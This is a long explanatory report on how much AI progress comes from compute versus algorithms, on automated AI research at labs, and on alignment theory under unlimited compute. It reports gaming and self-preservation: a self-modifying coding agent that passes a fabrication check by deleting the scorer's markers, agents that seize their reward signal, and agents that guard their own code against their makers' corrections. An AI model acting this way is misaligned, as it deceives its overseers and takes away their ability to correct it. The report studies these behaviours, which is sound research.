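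Small errors in the slopes grow large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful version of the check gave a range of 17 to 2.2 million. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformers little chance to benefit from looking far back in a text.

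The rise from 7.9-fold to 29-fold was measured without extrapolation, so the claim that the advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the 3,360-fold figure. The two scale-dependent changes also still accounted for most of the gain in all of these checks.

Their share may be higher than 88%, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates it at 7-fold with 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold with 10^20. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind recent models is also scale-dependent, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes, but nobody has measured this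 cleanly.

### Progress without inventions

If f grows with compute, a company can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose it trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with about four times more compute. Its methods get 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM but, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A figure such as "threefold a year" therefore means little without a reference method and an amount of compute.

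Forethought calculates the difference using figures from an earlier version of the experiments. With compute growing as it did historically, methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. If the budget had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, they would have become 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM.

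This doesn't necessarily undermine estimates that a company makes each year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company instead ran its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain at the 2025 budget would be 2.5-fold. The two figures are close because compute only tripled between the measurements. When the transformer is measured against the LSTM, by contrast, the gain includes the effect of many years of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that companies use the yearly method and wants them to publish the data.

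### The record in late 2026

Recent estimates of progress are faster than the older ones, partly because they measure something broader than loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each test b a difficulty D_b, and fitted

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α_b determines how quickly scores on the test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. No model has to take every test, so the method can compare models released years apart. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year, twice the usual figure from studies of loss.

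Kaplan points out that test scores, unlike loss, also reflect reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. If spread over a few years, that would account for a good part of the difference between threefold and sixfold. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, which training FLOP doesn't include.

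The companies also emphasized methods in their disclosures in late 2026. Kaplan said in December that methods had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. The Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN notes that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

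OpenAI's loss record is harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models released since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. By the 2022 scaling law, halving a model's distance from the lowest possible loss takes about 90 times more compute, and halving what remains takes another 90-fold increase. If compute grows by the same factor each year, the decline in loss should therefore slow down.

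In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that an acceleration at OpenAI could come from a backlog of improvements. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements at once and then use the larger computers it already had. An acceleration could also mean that OpenAI had found much better methods, perhaps with help from AI. gw doesn't claim to know which happened, but calls the more ordinary explanation, the backlog, "the null hypothesis to beat".

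A graph of loss against release date isn't enough to choose between these explanations, because it doesn't show how much compute each model used. According to gw, the sudden drop comes from ideas and compute together, after fixes to the same problems that had limited both.

### Growth since GPT-3

The progress since GPT-3 can still be roughly divided between compute and methods. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, and a Claude model trained in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP used about 320 times as much as GPT-3. The table combines these figures with yearly efficiency gains of threefold and sixfold. The last column gives the share of growth measured in orders of magnitude, so a tenfold gain from compute and a tenfold gain from methods would each count as half.

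| Model | Growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Total gain from methods | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 2025 | 1,600-fold | 3-fold | 240-fold | 43% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 1,600-fold | 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 55% |
| Claude at 10^26 FLOP, 2026 | 320-fold | 3-fold | 730-fold | 53% |
| Claude at 10^26 FLOP, 2026 | 320-fold | 6-fold | 47,000-fold | 65% |

Methods and computing power each contributed about half of the progress. The estimate assumes that the yearly rate was constant and the same for every company. Neither assumption is likely to be true. One correction for bias in the older studies, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, would cut their estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten. Most Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which would raise the share due to methods.

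The balance has probably shifted toward methods in the last few years, as Kaplan says. A Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 had three years earlier. Over the same period, methods would have become 27 times more efficient if they improved threefold a year, or 216 times if they improved sixfold. On a log scale, methods would account for between 68% and 77% of the combined gain. Their share would be lower for the strongest Claude models, which may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

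### Why the two can't be fully separated

Even perfect records would not determine these percentages, because the value of a method depends on the compute budget. Suppose a laboratory starts with a small LSTM and ends with a transformer of 2017 size. If it changes the network first, the new design is worth a factor of about 8, and all later growth counts as compute. If it buys the bigger computer first, the same design is worth a factor of about 77. The laboratory ends up with the same model either way, so neither figure is the true contribution of the design.

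The value of extra compute also depends on the method. If the fitted curves held that far, giving an LSTM a trillion times more compute would reduce its avoidable loss by only as much as giving a transformer 440 million times more. LSTMs were still a leading design for language models in 2016, so someone asking then whether a trillion times more compute would be enough should have been less confident than Kokotajlo was about the methods of 2020.

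Developing methods also takes compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by experimental compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times more compute for experiments makes progress 2.8 times faster with the same researchers. The exponents are assumptions, but researchers clearly need computers to find out which of their ideas work.

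How much credit ideas and compute each deserve is therefore a poor question. Kokotajlo avoids the problem by specifying the methods and the amount of compute, then asking whether they would be enough together. That question has a definite answer, even though nobody can run the experiment.

The curves also bear on the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. Extended to smaller amounts of computation, they cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM has the lower loss. The Stanford laboratory's PDP-10 would have needed about four months for that much calculation. The exact crossing point is uncertain because this is another extrapolation beyond the tested range. If it is roughly right, someone at Stanford in 1976 who invented both networks and compared them for a month could have rejected the transformer because its loss was higher.

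## Whether compute can find the missing ideas

Computers can look for ideas, so more compute might help even if AI lacks ideas rather than compute. A program that proposes new methods and tests each one can run more tests with more compute. Kokotajlo's budget of 10^35 FLOP would be enough for about 300 billion training runs of GPT-3's size, or 200 million of Grok 4's. But 300 billion blind tests would cover every combination of only 38 yes-or-no design choices. A practical search therefore needs a score to guide it, or a set of candidates in which good ones are fairly common.

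### What the searches look through

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed that researchers stop designing AI by hand and instead build an "AI-generating algorithm". The algorithm would learn how to structure a network, how the network should learn, and which tasks it should train on.

Researchers at Google had already automated part of the work of designing network structures. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had one network propose designs for others, trained 12,800 of these designs on small photographs, and scored each by its accuracy on photographs not used in training. The best was about as accurate as the best human designs. Other researchers later found that designs picked at random from a similar set of options often did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the success was due to the people who chose the options.

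AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, searched for learning rules using much less helpful building blocks. Its candidates were short programs made of basic mathematical operations, and evolution started from empty programs. The search rediscovered the standard way to train a small neural network. Good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12 even for trivial tasks, so each test had to use very little compute, and the project ran the candidates on tiny image problems. But the right idea can fail such small tests, as the transformer might have failed a comparison on 1976 hardware.

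Practice tasks are the hardest of the three to score. A system that Clune helped build kept obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for its simulated walkers. This rule is sensible, but a moderately difficult task can still teach nothing useful.

Language models can propose better changes than random mutation does. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses them to improve programs. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it, language models suggest edits, and the system keeps and varies the best results. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also made one step in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

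Clune and colleagues went further that year with a coding agent that rewrites its own software. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, they scored the agent on whether it made up the results of tools it had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

### Companies with slower researchers

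The newest searches let AI systems choose the experiments. Forecasters disagree about how much a large number of automated AI researchers would speed up progress if the compute for experiments stayed the same. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland reverse the question by imagining a company whose researchers are much slower than ours.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
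|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading company that hired quickly | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company gets 10 million chip-years of compute in total. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one year.

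Greenblatt and Lifland expect NormalCorp to need a tenth of its year or less to match SlowCorp's whole output. They argue that if having fewer, slower and weaker researchers slows progress that much, having more, faster and better ones should speed it up by about as much. AutomatedCorp would then progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

The comparison may not be symmetrical. People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to allow for this. They also consider whether companies already balance staff against compute, so that losing staff would hurt more than adding staff would help. In the same way, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly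 helps. They doubt that this matters much, because the compute used in AI research has varied by over seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012 without making either staff or compute useless. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and have the same computers. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that working at our speed would hardly help them.

A commenter on the post thought that the bottleneck was the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which had not grown along with total compute. The commenter argued that developers could hardly have invented reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, because a model that weak would have shown no benefit. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could settle for a smaller final run of about 10^25 FLOP and do many experiments near that size. The final run would then use perhaps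 three orders of magnitude less compute, a loss equivalent to a bit more than four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal speed, the company would make that up in about eleven weeks. This reply assumes that the important discoveries are possible at 10^25 FLOP.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for how output depends on two inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

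Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labor, and Y is the speed of progress in AI software. All three are measured relative to their current levels, so each equals 1 today. The halves give K and L equal weight.

The substitution parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the speed is a simple average of the inputs, and either can fully replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), which is close to Tadepalli's assumption about Anthropic. When ρ is below 0, plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other.

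Suppose that ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As labor grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = (½)^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

Even unlimited numbers of perfect researchers could therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold.

| Research labor | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
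| Unlimited | No cap | 32 | 5.7 |

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to ρ = −0.4, to argue that limited compute would soon stop any acceleration from software alone.

The formula also quantifies the objection about wheat. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff, and they work 50 times slower, which we can treat roughly as 250 times less labor. At ρ = −0.2, this slows progress by a factor of 33, while 250 times more labor speeds it up by a factor of only 7.6. At ρ = 0, both factors are 16. Greenblatt and Lifland's symmetry therefore holds in this model only if ρ is close to 0.

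The cap also applies when compute grows but the researchers stay the same, as when Kokotajlo's fairy multiplies compute by a trillion. At ρ = −0.2, research would go about 31 times faster, so five years would produce about 157 years of progress at the old rate, before accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find. If AI systems could do the research, more compute would increase both labor and experiments, and the formula has no cap when both inputs grow.

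### Reasons to doubt the cap

Forethought considers the economists' figures weak evidence about AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over factors of thousands. In those settings the number of workers grew, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In one survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, a process that takes people years but might take fast AI systems only days.

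Compute matters to researchers mainly because it lets them run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models, so the supposedly fixed input to research grows. Forethought argues against the view that only experiments near the largest scale count. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments anyone could run fell over ten years, yet progress did not slow down. This argument is weaker for ideas whose value grows with scale, such as the transformer, which a laboratory limited to small experiments would have badly underestimated.

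Researchers may also have several routes to better AI, such as improving the software around an existing model, and can choose whichever needs the least compute. Bottlenecks would cap overall progress only if every route had one.

Forethought relies most on these alternative routes and on how implausible the low caps seem. A cap below 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress even tenfold. The author therefore thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. That may be right, but it infers ρ from a guess about the cap instead of the cap from ρ, so the formula adds little evidence of its own. The author gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

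### Claude against 24 experts

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results but could not write code. A second model, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 GPU.

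Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were recruited to do the same job with the same programmer. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model matched that score in 20 hours when the expert had taken 40, its compute multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) across seven tasks, having refused an eighth. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores showed no such acceleration and doubled only about every 15 months, so the models were improving more in how soon they reached good results than in how good those results were.

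Jaffe and Sherburn also tried to improve a model's judgment with more compute. They made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%. The confidence interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature, and none contained a new component. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined known ones. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention to improve the results, so the test is better evidence about using known ideas well than about finding missing ones.

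### AI-led research at Anthropic

Companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models did the rating, and people supervised the work. The work Claude led could contain much more or much less than a quarter of the ideas.

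The speed of progress is better evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

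Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labor the doubling required. Better algorithms account for only part of progress, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Under the square-root formula, that takes 2^2 to 3^2, or four to nine, times as much research labor. Because the easy ideas run out sooner at the higher speed, Cotra guesses that the multiple is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported a multiple of about 12.

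The result depends on the formula. With ρ at −0.4, the initial range of 4 to 9 becomes 5 to 22. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times faster, and contrasts this with an Anthropic estimate that implied they would need to work about 40 times faster. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the extreme case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would at most double output.

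### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The clearest case of a company turning compute into a discovery is in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

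It is less certain that compute supplied the main idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people found the promising direction and the agents did the enormous job of following it to the end. Even if OpenAI is right, mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely and recognized its importance.

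Proofs suit a search by many agents because a proof checker can confirm intermediate results as well as the final proof. Once one agent has proved an intermediate result, 9,999 others can rely on it, so work done in parallel accumulates. The agents can also pursue thousands of bad ideas, because a failed proof uses up only compute.

In open-ended research, experts disagree about what is promising. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. When researchers first rated proposals on their own, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose after discussion and the removal of ratings that people were unsure about. A researcher would agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model at the time. Ten thousand agents trained to satisfy such a judge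 could become very good at writing proposals that sound promising, whether or not they are.

AI research falls between these cases. A model's loss is quick to measure and unambiguous, so a search can improve it. It takes longer to find out whether a change that lowers a small model's loss will also help a large one, or whether loss is the right thing to improve.

### How far automated research will go

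Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this an extrapolation, not a forecast. In a second model, progress could sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI did all the research, but over at most half of it if a third of the spending still went to people. Anthropic expects the trend, "given enough compute", to lead to a system that can design its own successor, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that this is not inevitable.

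Ege Erdil, who wrote some of the analyses of evolution and compute, expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that algorithmic insights may become steadily harder to find, and that better algorithms are a poor substitute for more compute and data. Research may also matter less to the economy than AI companies assume. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and 50% to giving workers more equipment and other capital. This argument is about economic growth and does not rule out faster AI research.

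In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. But they think people and organizations will determine how fast AI changes the world, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a machine can verify the answer and tasks where it can't. METR's doubling and most of TasteVal's results come from tasks where a machine can verify the answer, so they don't count against this view.

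Jaffe and Sherburn ran one small test in which they hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to invent their own measures of success. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. But both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so the newer model's was still about nine times the older one's, compared with eight times when the models could see their scores.

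## Stating a safe goal with unlimited computing power

More compute helps a search only if somebody can define success for it. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he cofounded, have argued that for alignment nobody could do this even with an unlimited computer. Nate Soares set out the case for MIRI in 2015. It has three premises:

1. With unlimited computing power, people could already write a highly intelligent program.
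2. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to write a program that would reliably pursue a goal its makers had chosen.
3. A problem that nobody can solve with unlimited computing power is also unsolved with less.

If these claims are true, alignment research lacks ideas as well as computing power. The argument also suggests a method called unbounded analysis, in which researchers ignore limits on computing power, try to write a program that solves the problem, and study where they get stuck.

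The first premise relies on AIXI, the formula for an ideal reward-seeking agent. Soares imagines an indestructible box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A version of AIXI that tested every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box would become very good at vision.

The third premise is nearly a matter of logic. A program that works on an ordinary computer also works on a more powerful one, so anyone who can solve the problem with limited computing power can also solve it with unlimited computing power. When a commenter suggested that extra computing power might make the problem harder, Soares replied that a programmer could leave the extra power unused. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise and about whether the unlimited version of the problem is a useful guide to the practical one.

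### Seizing the reward signal

Soares's box has to be indestructible because the program never checks how a hypothesis gets its score. If some plan would break the box open and make it report the highest score forever, an exhaustive search will find and choose that plan. Researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but poorly captures what people wanted.

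Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave ideal agents a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a device, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. The highest possible reward is 1. Using the device is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use it at the latest when

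P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 67%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%. A higher reward for honest work means the agent must be more certain before it cheats, but doesn't prevent it from cheating.

Changing what the agent seeks doesn't easily solve this. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would program the device to display success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would program it to produce an easily predicted sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would mostly avoid the device, because it learns little from signals it wrote itself, but its goal doesn't protect people.

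*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the problem comes from the limits of what rewards can teach an agent. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that its goal is to bring about such a state, or that its goal is to get the reward sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, which gives the agent a reason to take control of how the reward is sent.

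Small programs can show the same behavior for a different reason. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with a common reinforcement learning method and a reward for relieving an internal "need". The total reward for relief was capped. Solving the task was the best policy at every setting tested, but in both tasks the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for relieving a need restored the intended behavior. An ideal agent seizes the signal because that is its best policy, so more compute can't prevent it. Better training might have helped these agents, which had settled on a worse policy than they could have found.

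In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that an agent should treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, instead of as the valuable thing itself. Similarly, someone who wants a warm room gains nothing by holding a match to the thermometer. Everitt and Hutter also restricted the agent's actions with a rule stated in terms of its own beliefs, so that nobody has to list every form of tampering.

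Bill Hibbard proposed defining the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* grants that this requires an accurate model, but points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. Hibbard's proposal does not solve the problem of finding the goal in a model that nobody has seen in advance.

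### The diamond problem

Soares asks how someone would program a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The goal is absurd but easy to define, so if nobody can write even this program, the difficulty doesn't come only from the complexity of human values.

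One of AIXI's hypotheses might perfectly predict every image from a webcam but have no label showing which of its ones and zeros represent carbon. Rewarding AIXI for webcam images of diamonds would only give it a reason to put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, describes an agent called AIXI-atomic that has more convenient hypotheses. It considers only simulated universes of up to 10^100 classical atoms, all written in one format. In this format, carbon is object type 6, and each atom is followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A short formula can then count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

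Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the agent's experiments reveal nuclear physics. None of the agent's hypotheses describes our universe, so the simplest one that fits the data is probably a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in that imaginary outer universe. It would give no weight to real diamonds, because nothing in them counts as an atom of type 6 under its formula.

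A person would simply redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. It is harder to write a general rule that makes such changes correctly for discoveries nobody has foreseen. Even with carbon, somebody has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since its nucleus has two more neutrons than the usual kind. Such choices are more serious when the goal involves people. A machine that learns to describe minds by their parts would need to decide how much a chimpanzee counts. It could ask its programmers, but it would first have to work out which parts of its new model represent them.

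One commenter on Soares's post suspected that the puzzle comes from using AIXI. With unlimited computing power, an agent can replace its rough descriptions with one exact model. A real system lacks the computing power to do this, so it has to keep several models, perhaps one for rocks and another for atoms, and connect them. Developers would need to solve much of the problem of connecting models to build a capable system at all. This is a good objection to using the unlimited case as a guide, but it leaves open whether the goal still refers to the right concept when the models change.

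### Self-modification and successors

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that their own mind is running inside the game. AIXI therefore cannot understand that an anvil dropped on its computer would stop it from thinking.

The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a very simple world that returns each action as the reward. If an adversary chooses the actions, the predictor may never reliably learn this pattern. An agent choosing its own actions might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the failure would occur in practice.

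Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version called reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include machines as powerful as the agent itself. It can therefore reason about agents like itself, which ordinary AIXI can't do. This is progress on a problem that once looked hopeless, but they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement, because it still has unlimited computing power. It would gain nothing from a faster version of itself.

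Ring and Orseau considered what happens when the world can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward at every step, and only a change to its code can interrupt this. They show that, in a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code. The change it prevents might be its makers' attempt to correct a mistake.

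An agent that can build a better version of itself also needs a reason to trust that version. It can simulate its successor exactly only if it is larger than the successor, so relying on simulation would make each generation smaller than the last. It therefore has to approve a successor without knowing everything the successor will do. Similarly, people trust chess programs to win without being able to predict their moves.

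The agent could require a proof before trusting its successor. Suppose that both act only on what they can prove in the same system of logic. The agent then needs to know that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this about itself in general, so the agent could fully trust only successors that reason in a weaker system. An unlimited search for proofs wouldn't remove this obstacle. The obstacle may come from requiring strict proof, so agents that reason with probabilities may avoid it, but someone would have to show how.

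### Solutions that are too easy

Assuming unlimited computing power can also lead to answers from which we learn nothing. For example, an agent that can simulate its successor exactly can easily decide whether to trust it, but only because the assumption removes the difficulty of judging a successor it can't simulate. The remedy is to state which difficulty the assumption removed and require the next solution to handle it. Here, the next solution must work even if the successor is as large as the agent.

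A formula can also contain a term that names a confusion without resolving it. Someone could write a chess program that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and discover the gap only when they had to write the function that calculates it. Similarly, a theorist could say that an agent maximizes its expected reward plus R, where R is the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware. Nobody knows how to compute R, so the formula is incomplete even though it looks finished. Trying to write the full formula as a program exposes the gap, but other mistakes are harder to catch because no one can run the program. If a paper of this kind was very easy to write, its author probably left out the difficult part.

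### Programs with partial guarantees

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program is aligned, for reasons related to the halting problem. If this is right, even unlimited computing power wouldn't let us pick a safe program by checking every program for alignment. Researchers can still try to design a particular program so that its safety can be proved, and they have had some success with this.

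*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent maximizes only its reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time it could affect the outside world, the episode is over, so it gains nothing from seeking power there. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, the agent eventually stops seeking outside power and earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The operator still has to judge the agent's work before anyone can see the consequences, so the agent has an incentive to produce plans that only look good.

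Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use pessimism instead of a sealed room. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow a reward as low as −L. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar situation and a great deal to lose. Suppose that L is 99 and that a plan has a probability p of leading immediately to −99 forever, and otherwise earns 1 forever. Its value is

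(1 − p) − 99p = 1 − 100p

The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its best plan is worth −1 or less, which in this example means a 2% risk of disaster. To learn from its mentors, it also hands over control at random, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match or exceed its best mentor at nearly every step. They also prove that, when it acts on its own, it never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. An event is simple if a short program could recognize it. The guarantee does not cover harms that take a long program to recognize, and the mentors must already be safe.

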